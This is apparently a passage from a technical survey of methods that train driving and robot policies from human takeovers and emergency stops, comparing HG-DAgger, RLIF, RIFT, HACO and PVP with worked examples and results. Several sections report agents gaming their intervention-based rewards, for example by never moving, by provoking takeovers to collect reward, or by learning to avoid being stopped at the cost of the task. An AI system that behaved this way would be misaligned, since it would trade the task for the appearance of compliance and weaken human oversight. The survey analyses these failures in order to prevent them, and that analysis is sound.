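DAgger works well when the expert is a program. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why it suits human drivers badly. People steer by feeling how the car responds, but under DAgger their steering affects the car only some of the time, or never. The controls seem to lag, so drivers overcorrect, and the agent learns from these distorted actions. Meanwhile, a half-trained policy is partly in control of the car.

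In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a human supervisor decides who drives. The policy drives until the supervisor judges the situation unsafe. The supervisor then takes over, brings the car back to safety without interruption and returns control. The training data consists only of the original demonstrations and the supervisor's actions during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart. Every method began with 10,000 demonstrated steps and received up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger. In a test with a real car and virtual obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six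 departures. However, each method drove only about a kilometre, so by the $3/n$ rule HG-DAgger's true rate could still be as high as three collisions per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues also caution that the real-car data are too limited to be conclusive.

### Repairing a mistake or avoiding it

In the braking example so far, only immediate hard braking saves the car. Suppose instead that the obstacle comes into view 40 decisions, or four seconds, before the last moment when braking hard eight times can still save the car. A careful driver would slow down gently, but the agent holds its speed until the supervisor takes over at the last moment and brakes hard eight times.

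HG-DAgger keeps the eight hard brakes and discards the 40 decisions before them. The agent therefore learns to brake hard at the last moment, but the new data has no examples of slowing down earlier. Braking late is better than crashing, but the car still gets into an emergency at every obstacle. If the agent copies each hard brake with a probability of 0.99, it will hit about 8% of obstacles.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this point. A policy trained only on recoveries can come close to the expert's behaviour after a takeover and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for one, because its training loss covers only the states in which the expert was in control.

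Their experiments with a one-tenth-scale car show a milder form of the problem. HG-DAgger learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions from only 223 steps of human control. But the car weaved, and its steering was almost twice as jerky as the human driver's, because much of its training data consisted of abrupt recoveries.

### Penalising the need for a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, also discuss a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. They argue that the agent should learn to avoid such situations, and that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, derives its reward entirely from the timing of interventions:

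1. Start with an initial policy and, optionally, a small amount of earlier data.
2. Let the agent act while a person watches.
3. If the person intervenes at step $t$, give the transition from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ a reward of −1. Give all other transitions a reward of 0.
4. Let the person steer for a few steps if they wish, and store those transitions as well.
5. Train the agent on everything in the store with an off-policy algorithm (Luo and colleagues use RLPD), then return to step 2.

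TD learning carries the penalty back to earlier decisions. If the braking car holds its speed for 40 decisions and a takeover follows, the last decision has a value of −1 and the first has a value of $-\gamma^{39}$, or −0.68 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Slowing down early enough to avoid the takeover has a value of 0, so the agent has an incentive to slow down even though nobody demonstrated it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first decision has a value of only −0.14, so the incentive to act early is weaker.

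A car that never moves also avoids the takeover. Under this reward, its return is 0, the highest possible and the same as that of a car that drives well and slows down in time. Their returns differ only if the supervisor also intervenes when the car wastes time.

Luo and colleagues assume that experts do intervene for such faults. Their simulated expert steps in with probability

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

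Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's policy, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the value function by which the expert judges both. The expert tolerates a loss of up to $\delta$, and $\beta$ is close to 1, for example 0.95. The formula represents the expert's judgement and skill separately, since an expert may recognise a poor action without being able to do the task well. It also applies in every state, so this expert would usually object to a parked car if standing still meant a loss greater than $\delta$.

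The method did best against DAgger and HG-DAgger when the expert was unskilled. The table shows the results with the weakest experts on three simulated tasks. A score of 100 equals that of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turns a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged robot walks | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
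| One-legged robot hops | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

The column for random timing shows that much of the benefit came from the timing of the expert's interventions. The comparison favours RLIF, though, because the simulated expert could judge actions much better than it could perform them, and methods that copy actions cannot use that judgement. RLIF's results got worse when Luo and colleagues made the expert's judgement worse. With the most skilled walking expert, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly above RLIF's 109, when the expert took over at random with a probability of 85% at each step.

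Luo and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best one, $\pi^*$:

$$V_{\pi^*} - V_{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V_{\pi^*} - V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\ V_{\pi^*} - V_{\pi_{\text{exp}}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ corresponds to $Q_{\text{ref}}$, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from these two policies. The bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with the expert's own shortfall, $V_{\pi^*} - V_{\pi_{\text{exp}}}$. RLIF can therefore benefit from the expert's judgement or skill, whichever is better. But the proof assumes that interventions follow the formula above, and those of a supervisor who watches only for crashes don't.

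In two further tests, a real person supervised a real robot arm that worked from camera images. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds. The timing of the person's interventions was evidently informative enough for these tasks, perhaps because a supervisor can easily see when the arm is making no progress.

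### Using both timing and corrections

In car experiments with their own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and all earlier steps as good enough. The agent also learned to copy what the person did during the takeover. For the braking car, this means 25 good-enough decisions, 15 bad ones and eight hard brakes to copy.

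EIL then fits a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where a lower score is better, to three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{for good-enough decisions} \\ Q_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{for bad decisions} \\ Q_\theta(s,a_E) &< Q_\theta(s,a') && \text{for the person's action } a_E \text{ and any other action } a' \end{aligned}$$

The threshold $B$ can be any fixed number, such as 0. Such a score is a proxy value, meaning it is fitted to human approval or correction instead of a reward. HACO and Proxy Value Propagation, two methods for learning from takeovers, also train value functions without a task reward.

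EIL doesn't use TD learning, so the designer has to decide how many decisions before a takeover to label as bad. If the braking car needs to start slowing 30 decisions before the takeover, labelling only the last 15 as bad would mark the first 15 as acceptable, even though they also caused the problem.

On the sharp right turn, EIL needed 311 steps of human control, somewhat more than HG-DAgger, but its steering was nearly as smooth as the human driver's. Simulations also showed that a supervisor who intervenes too readily prevents mistakes the agent could learn from, while one who intervenes too rarely provides hardly any feedback. In a racing game, an expert's inconsistent judgments of similar situations limited how much the agent could learn.

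Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace fixed labels with a model of the person's decision to intervene. People usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so the model includes $\hat\pi$, a guess at what the person expects the robot to do. If the person would choose action $a$, the probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s,a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

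where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ is the effort of intervening. With $c = 1$, the person intervenes 16% of the time if the robot's expected action is as good as their own, and 98% of the time if it is worse by 3. The absence of an intervention is therefore also evidence that the robot was doing well. MILE trains the policy and the guess $\hat\pi$ together, so that the model predicts the interventions that occurred and the policy imitates the person's corrections.

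MILE taught a real robot arm to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The initial policy could not do this, but after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time. HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods in the comparison improved little. In a study with ten volunteers, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than a separately trained neural network.

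The model uses only the current state, but people may wait to see how a failure develops while they can still correct it. It also assumes that people know what the robot will do. Huang and colleagues' study of the Pong-playing policy gives reason to doubt this, since many participants chose to take over in situations they had just seen the policy handle.

### Why avoiding interventions can leave bad policies

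Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse when the timing of interventions is enough to teach a task. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $d(s,a)$ is the visitation distribution of a policy, its rate of interventions is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

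The supervisor's behaviour fixes $\phi$, so the intervention rate is a linear function of $d$. Each visitation distribution is a point with one coordinate for every pair of state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may choose at random, the points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The points with the lowest intervention rate make up one face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side.

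If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from one ideal policy, only that policy avoids intervention, so learning to avoid interventions is the same as learning the task. But many policies that are useless for the task also avoid intervention if the supervisor objects to only one action in one state.

In the braking car example, one supervisor with an emergency stop might watch only for collisions, while another might also object to needlessly slow driving.

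| Policy | Stops per 1,000 episodes, collisions only | Stops per 1,000 episodes, collisions and slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds its speed | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes for obstacles | 0 | 0 |
| Drives slowly everywhere | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never moves | 0 | 1,000 |

Three of the four policies are equally good under the supervisor who watches only for collisions. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both minimise interventions. If the difference is small, any policy that minimises interventions will do. Here, driving slowly loses 10 points per episode, so the difference is at least about 10 points.

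More data from the same supervisor cannot close this gap, so the agent needs information from another source. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least two visitation distributions minimise interventions, any fixed rule for choosing between them is wrong for some task.

They also show that minimising interventions rules out more than the actions the supervisor objects to directly. An action may provoke no intervention and still lead to a state where one is unavoidable. For example, if the car holds its speed for too long, even hard braking will come too late. If interventions can be avoided altogether, a policy that minimises them must act before that point.

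Among policies that avoid interventions, RLIF does not favour those that do the task well. Its underlying algorithm adds a bonus for random choices, so as the bonus approaches zero, it selects the most random of these policies. If the bonus is too large, the intervention rate can rise.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose to get the missing information from the prior policy $\pi_0$, the policy that the agent already has before it learns from interventions. The prior policy may come from behaviour cloning, for example. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises

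$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new policy departs from the prior one in each state, and $\omega$ sets how heavily this departure is penalised. When $\omega$ is very small, the agent first minimises interventions. It then chooses among the remaining policies as if each action earned a reward of $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, with the same bonus for randomness, so it prefers actions that are more probable under the prior policy. Unlike RLIF's bonus, this term cannot raise the best policy's intervention rate above that of the prior policy.

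In practice, RIFT repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy until the task ends or the supervisor presses the emergency stop.
2. Give the stopped transition a reward of −1 and all others a reward of 0.
3. Update the policy with residual Q-learning, a method that adds a new reward to whatever the prior policy already does well, without needing to know the prior policy's original reward.

Suppose the braking car's prior policy drives normally but brakes hard for an obstacle with a probability of only 0.02 at each decision. Always choosing an action with prior probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\omega \ln(1/p)$ per decision. With $\omega = 0.001$, and ignoring discounting, eight hard brakes incur a total penalty of about 0.03, far less than the penalty of 1 for an emergency stop. Now suppose the prior policy also stays parked with a probability of 0.02 at each decision. Staying parked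 for 1,000 decisions would then incur a penalty of 3.9 per episode and avoid only 0.001, since obstacles are rare. Braking for obstacles and otherwise driving normally is therefore the better policy.

If $\omega$ were above about 0.03, the eight unusual actions would be penalised more than the emergency stop, and the agent would do better to let the supervisor stop the car. In Pronovost and colleagues' tests, values of $\omega$ that differed by a factor of 10 to 100 worked almost equally well.

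The right policy is optimal under RIFT's objective, but the agent still has to find it. Starting from this prior policy, the agent would almost never brake hard eight times in a row by chance, and an emergency stop, unlike a takeover, doesn't demonstrate that braking. When the obstacle is visible earlier, many combinations of coasting and gentle braking would also work, so the search is much easier.

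When a person stops a run, the update target should still include the estimated value of the next state, so that it is $-1 + \gamma V(s')$ instead of −1. Otherwise the agent loses all future reward on top of the penalty whenever someone stops it. In one test with no penalty for stops, this loss alone made the agent avoid being stopped at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed.

### Landing or avoiding the ground

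Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, and in two simulated walking and running tasks. All the experts were simulated. By default, a policy trained on the true reward supervised the agent and stopped it when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Both methods learned only from emergency stops, so RLIF did not have the human corrections that its original version can store.

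RIFT did better across the tasks, especially when the interventions were weak and the prior policy was good. In the running task, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down as it moved slowly forward, while the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

In the clearest example, a supervisor stopped the lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid being stopped, but RLIF stayed away from the ground, while RIFT landed. In another version, the supervisor also objected to some of the expert's own landings. RIFT then learned to approach more slowly, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

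Pronovost and colleagues also made the emergency stops late or unreliable. The table shows how often the lander succeeded afterwards, without a supervisor.

| Fault in the emergency stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Delayed by 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| Delayed by 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
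| Needless stop in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| Needless stop in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so the small differences in its column mean little. RIFT's advantage is clear in every row except the last, where almost every run ended early and the agent saw too little of the task.

These results do not show that a slow or inattentive supervisor would be safe. If the lander's run ended during a delay, the simulation recorded the stop on the final step, so the agent received its penalty even after a crash. A supervisor who misses 99% of steps also has many chances to react to a long-lasting problem, but would have only an 8% chance of intervening during the braking car's eight decisions.

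RIFT also depends on a prior policy that contains useful information about the task. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It landed successfully almost half the time, but RIFT barely changed its success rate. The prior policy had learned nothing beyond what the interventions showed, so staying close to it gave the agent no further guidance.

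### What interventions reveal about critical states

People probably intervene most reliably near danger, and an experiment by Kelly and colleagues suggests that the timing of takeovers identifies risky states well. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty during the most recent takeovers. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state above this threshold as when it started below it.

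In robot manipulation, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) similarly observes that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a narrow part of the task, and return control once it is through. The method therefore gives these corrections extra weight in training.

A supervisor who concentrates on danger provides little information about the rest of the task. RIFT fills that gap with a prior policy, but a rough reward function can also fill it. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on Atari games and simulated motorway driving with an imperfect reward and occasional human corrections. The combination worked better than either source alone, because the reward and the corrections tended to be wrong in different situations. The labellers corrected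 recorded clips, so they did not have to react in time.

Interventions can also fail to cover a danger. When the lander's supervisor watched only its horizontal movement, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which that supervisor never tried to prevent. Kelly and colleagues also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise and respond to danger quickly. In the original braking example, the emergency lasts 0.8 seconds, and one wrong decision at the start is fatal.

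Interventions also do not make emergencies more common. If the braking car needs one takeover per 1,000 episodes, RLIF receives a single reward of −1 in up to a million transitions, so its training batches hardly ever contain one. The experiments avoided this difficulty because every run included the hazards. The road always had obstacles, and the lander always had to land. The experiments show that agents can learn from interventions in dangerous situations, but not that an agent can learn a response it needs once in 1,000 runs.

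The agent also receives fewer corrections as it improves. In HG-DAgger's last round of training, the car needed so little help that Kelly and colleagues collected fewer corrections than planned. A learned blocker, a program trained to predict when the supervisor would step in, can keep stopping dangerous actions after the person has left, but the agent then gets less and less practice at the response the person taught it.

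## How can takeovers be turned into a value function?

During a takeover, the program can still record what the agent would have done, so every human step shows which action the person chose in that state and which they rejected. HG-DAgger uses only the chosen action, and RLIF uses only the moment of the interruption. A proxy value uses both actions. Training gives the person's action a high value and the rejected action a low one, and TD learning passes these values on to states where nobody intervened.

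TD learning could not produce the value function alone. If every reward is zero, the TD rule requires only that each value equal the discounted value of what follows, and setting every value to zero satisfies it. The human comparisons supply the values that TD learning then spreads.

### HACO

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced a method called HACO, in which a person with a steering wheel supervises a simulated car. Write $a_n$ for the action of the agent (the novice), $a_h$ for the person's action and $\hat a$ for whichever of the two the car executed. HACO fits its proxy value by minimising

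$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I\,\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big], \qquad y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

where $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The first term is a TD loss without a reward. The second pushes the value of the person's action up and that of the rejected action down. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that holds down the values of actions missing from the recordings.

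The term with the logarithm is an entropy bonus, which favours policies that vary their actions. An agent that explores more of the actions the person permits will reach high-value states more often, so TD learning has more chances to propagate their value to earlier states.

HACO also keeps a separate value function for the cost of interventions. At the first step of each takeover, the agent incurs a cost that depends on the angle between the two actions:

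$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}, \qquad Q^{\text{int}}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')\big]$$

For a car, each action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value. The cost is 0 if the agent and the person chose the same mix of the two, and 2 if they chose exactly opposite actions. The policy then maximises $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$ plus the entropy bonus.

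The angle matters because supervisors react late, and the agent may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. When Li and colleagues replaced the angle with a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point and never finished a route, like the hypothetical parked car in the discussion of RLIF.

### Proxy Value Propagation

A simpler method from an overlapping group of researchers replaces HACO's open-ended comparison with fixed targets. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper first presented in 2023, give the person's action a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), repeats these steps:

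1. Let the agent drive, and store each transition $(s, a_n, s')$ in a novice buffer $\mathcal{B}_n$.
2. While the person holds down a button, carry out the person's action instead, and store $(s, a_n, a_h, s')$ in a human buffer $\mathcal{B}_h$.
3. Draw half of each training batch from one buffer and half from the other.
4. Update $Q$ to reduce the loss below, and move the policy towards the actions with the highest $Q$.

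The complete loss is

$$J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q_\theta(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h \cup \mathcal{B}_n}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{TD loss without a reward}}$$

where $Q_{\hat\theta}$ is a delayed copy of the network, a common device for keeping TD learning stable. Everything else stays as in ordinary value-based reinforcement learning. For steering and acceleration, PVP builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and for tasks with a short list of actions it builds on deep Q-learning.

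Expanding the squares in the label loss gives $2\,(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h))$, which is twice HACO's comparison, plus $Q(s,a_n)^2 + Q(s,a_h)^2 + 2$. The squared terms stop the values from growing without limit. In HACO, nothing pulls the value of a rejected action back up, because the car never executed that action and the TD term never applies to it. Peng and colleagues tried the unbounded comparison in their own method, and it cut the success rate in CARLA from 73% to 27%.

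The labels conflict when the agent would choose the same action as the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor takes over from the braking car, and by the fifth decision the agent would also brake hard. The same action then receives both +1 and −1, so the best-fitting value is 0. AIM, a later method from the same group, labels the agent's action only if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a threshold.

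### Why not reward the human steps?

TD learning can't simply use a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each rejected one, because a TD update needs the state that followed the action. The car never carried out the rejected action, so nobody knows what state it would have led to, and trying it out could be dangerous.

That leaves only the reward of +1 for human steps, and the agent can collect it by driving badly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover that never ends is worth 100 and an eight-step takeover is worth 7.7, while flawless driving without a takeover is worth 0. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would always be in control, and it learned nothing useful no matter how much the person helped.

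A reward for human steps disappears as soon as the agent does the right thing without help. A label avoids this because it applies to the action, whoever performs it. Once $Q$ for hard braking in front of an obstacle is about 1, the agent can obtain that value by braking on its own.

HACO's proxy value has a milder form of the same flaw. When both terms in the published formula above are weighted equally, the value of $Q(s,a_h)$ that minimises it for a human step is $y + 0.5$, so each human step works like a step with a reward of 0.5. An intervention cost normally offsets this attraction to takeovers. When Li and colleagues removed that cost in one run, the car steered straight for the edge of the road, where a person would have had to take over, and its success rate in tests without a supervisor was zero.

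### What value reaches the step before a takeover?

PVP limits the value of a takeover, but a takeover can still give the steps before it a high value. The following derivation is not in the paper, but it uses only the published loss.

Suppose the agent holds its speed at step $t-1$, nobody objects, and the supervisor takes over at step $t$. Step $t-1$ has no label, so only the TD loss sets its value:

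$$Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) \approx \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_t,a')$$

In state $s_t$, the person's action has a value of about 1 and the rejected action has a value of about −1. The maximum value in $s_t$ is therefore about 1, so the step before the takeover has a value of about $\gamma \times 1 = 0.99$.

With continuous controls such as steering, the program cannot search every action for the one with the highest value, so it uses the action the policy would choose. The step before the rejected action is worth about −0.99 while the policy would still choose that action, and about +0.99 once the policy has learned the person's correction.

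The TD loss also includes human steps, so their fitted values lie between 1 and the discounted value of the next step. This makes little difference here, because the first step of an eight-step takeover still has a value of about 0.99 if the two losses have equal weight and nothing of value follows the takeover.

In the version of the braking example where the obstacle is visible for 40 decisions before the supervisor brakes, holding speed at the first of those decisions is worth $0.99^{40}$, or 0.67, once the agent has learned to brake. Slowing down gently leads to states that no supervisor ever labelled, so its value can be close to 0. The loss therefore favours driving up to the danger and then responding correctly. Under RLIF, holding speed at that first decision was worth −0.68.

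PVP thus teaches the agent how to respond to danger more directly than how to avoid it. A supervisor can offset this by taking over early and slowing down gently, which puts the +1 label on the cautious action. Labels on ordinary driving also help, because they give high value to states along the safe route. Peng and colleagues advised their supervisors to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which provides some of these labels.

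HACO's intervention cost works in the opposite direction. If the agent and the person chose opposite actions, the takeover has a cost of 2, and TD learning assigns 1.98 to the step before it and 1.34 to the first of the 40 decisions. But HACO discourages the approach to a danger only for as long as the agent would mishandle it. $Q^{\text{int}}$ is calculated with the current policy choosing the next action, so once the policy brakes correctly in $s_t$, $Q^{\text{int}}$ no longer predicts a takeover and the cost fades. RLIF's penalty lasts longer because it is assigned to the step that led into the takeover.

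*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in robotics. It adds a small bonus to the task reward for steps taken by a human. With a single value function, the bonus flowed back to the steps that had triggered the takeover. In a small grid world, it spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on the way to its goal. In simulated robot tasks, success fell as the bonus grew.

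Their remedy is to train two value functions. The first learns from the task reward alone. The second adds the bonus but takes the value of the next state from the first, so the bonus cannot propagate to earlier states. With this change, success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5.

PVP could not use this remedy directly because it has no task reward. The first value function would be zero everywhere, leaving no value to propagate. When Peng and colleagues switched off the TD loss, the success rate dropped from 86% to 22%, so PVP depends on the same backward propagation of value that makes approaching danger look attractive.

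Another option is to correct the values of the earlier steps explicitly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out that when a person rescues a run, its success can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that came before. Their method pushes the values of up to ten of the agent's steps before each takeover below that of a reference action learned from successful human runs. The designer chooses this number, as with the 15 bad steps in Expert Intervention Learning, and ten steps would cover only the last quarter of the 40 decisions.

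### Driving with a human supervisor

The main experiments used MetaDrive, where a car has to reach a destination through heavy traffic, avoiding traffic cones and parked vehicles. The agent trained on fifty road layouts and was tested on another fifty, where it drove alone. The table shows Peng and colleagues' results with a keyboard as the control device. TD3, SAC and PPO are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that received the simulator's reward. Intervention weighted regression (IWR) is an imitation method that gives extra weight to corrections.

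| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 1 million | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | none | 1 million | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| PPO | none | 1 million | 24,340 | 3.41 | 69% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
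| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |

With PVP, crashes in training fell from thousands to about 77, and the trained car reached more destinations than cars trained by any other method. But it crashed 0.90 times per test episode, almost twice as often as the car TD3 trained on rewards (0.47). A person driving the same task crashed 0.39 times per episode.

The drop in training crashes also comes mostly from the shorter training. PVP had 1.9 crashes per 1,000 training steps and TD3 had 1.7, so the supervised car crashed about as often per step but needed 25 times fewer steps. Having fewer crashes is still a great improvement for anyone who has to pay for them.

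A successful episode in this benchmark can include crashes. If crashes had occurred only in the 14% of episodes that failed, those episodes would have needed more than six crashes each to produce the overall average. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the car brakes or swerves in time. Longer trips can't explain much of the gap between PVP and TD3, since PVP's average return, which mostly measures distance covered, was only 11% higher. The pull towards danger derived above is a possible cause, but so is the much smaller amount of practice, and the experiment can't separate them.

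Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered test crashes to 0.77 per episode but also lowered the success rate to 76%. With other control devices, PVP's success rate was 81% for a steering wheel and 92% for a gamepad, but the cars crashed more often in tests, 1.54 and 1.31 times per episode respectively.

In CARLA, the agent saw a bird's-eye image of a town and trained for 24,000 steps, with a human in control for 6,600 of them. It completed 73% of its test routes, compared with 60% for IWR, 47% for HG-DAgger and 40% for HACO. TD3 and PPO completed none after a million training steps. The agents were trained and tested in the same town, so these results don't show that the skill carries over to new roads.

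Several features of PVP seem to matter in CARLA:

| Version of PVP | Human steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 6,600 | 73% |
| One mixed buffer, drawn uniformly | 2,800 | 33% |
| No data from the agent's own driving | 4,200 | 33% |
| Simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 47% |
| Policy with random variation | 12,300 | 20% |

These numbers are rough. Each reinforcement learning result in MetaDrive comes from five runs, but most results for the other human-supervised methods and for the reduced versions of PVP have no measure of spread. The researchers reported spread wherever they had repeated a run, so these results probably come from single runs, as human supervision is expensive. In CARLA, the success rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives for each.

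The researchers also tested each policy at several points in its training and reported the best result, which inflates every method's success rate. If ten saved versions of a policy all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested for 50 episodes, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average.

HACO's results vary more than such effects easily explain. In the original paper, Li and colleagues reported 83% success in MetaDrive, with 0.79 crashes per test episode, after 30,000 steps with a steering wheel. The person supplied about 8,300 of those steps, and the car crashed 30 times in training. In the later comparison by Peng and colleagues, HACO reached 36% success after 40,000 steps with a steering wheel, and 0% with a gamepad. They attribute the gamepad result to people pushing the stick to its limits, because HACO does not bound the values it gives to such extreme actions. That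 does not explain the gap between the two steering-wheel results. Differences between individual supervisors may explain it, and could also affect the other rows.

A later experiment comes closer to measuring the critical behaviour itself. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) replaced the person with a trained driving program whose preferred action was available at every moment. It classed a state as safety-critical if the program's preferred action was a sudden brake or a sharp turn, and measured how often the agent's action deviated from the program's in those states. Under PVP, the deviation rate fell quickly, which supports the view that the labels teach the response to danger directly. However, the formula for safety-critical states only requires the program's action to exceed a minimum size, so strong acceleration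 on a clear road also counts.

### The car that forgot how to pull away

PVP uses two buffers to counter forgetting. Peng and colleagues describe a car that sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode, even though the supervisor had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few of the stored transitions showed it. In a single buffer, transitions from the agent's own driving far outnumbered them. Drawing half of every batch from the human buffer restored the behaviour. RLPD uses the same equal split for demonstrations.

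The ablation in CARLA is consistent with this account. With one mixed buffer, human steps made up only 12% of the data sampled for training, compared with 50% under equal sampling, and success fell from 73% to 33%. But the supervisor also provided less than half as many human steps in that run, so the change in sampling may not explain the whole drop.

Pulling away makes up a small share of all steps, but every episode begins with it, so the supervisor notices at once when the car has forgotten how and can demonstrate it again. If an obstacle appears only once in 1,000 episodes, the supervisor can't see that the car has forgotten how to respond until the obstacle appears again.

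For the braking car, equal sampling would still help a great deal. Suppose a supervisor drives two full episodes, then watches for 1,000 more and takes over once, for eight hard brakes. The human buffer then holds 2,008 transitions. Half of a batch of 256 contains

$$128 \times \frac{8}{2{,}008} \approx 0.5$$

of the braking steps, or one every two batches, compared with one every 488 batches under uniform sampling. However, the balance is between human data and agent data, not between emergencies and routine. If the supervisor also makes 12,000 steps of minor steering corrections, the figure drops to one braking step every 14 batches. Designers who want to protect an emergency response would need a third buffer for it, or some other way of drawing it more often.

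### What the method demands of the supervisor

Peng and colleagues state that the method requires people who can demonstrate the task, always act well, and stay attentive throughout training. It would therefore not suit a robot whose many joints no person can control directly.

They also prove a bound on how often the shared system of agent and supervisor does something the person would not want during training. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the agent's action is bad and the supervisor fails to step in, $\epsilon$ the probability that the supervisor's own action is bad, and $\psi$ the share of steps with a takeover. The discounted number of bad actions is then at most

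$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

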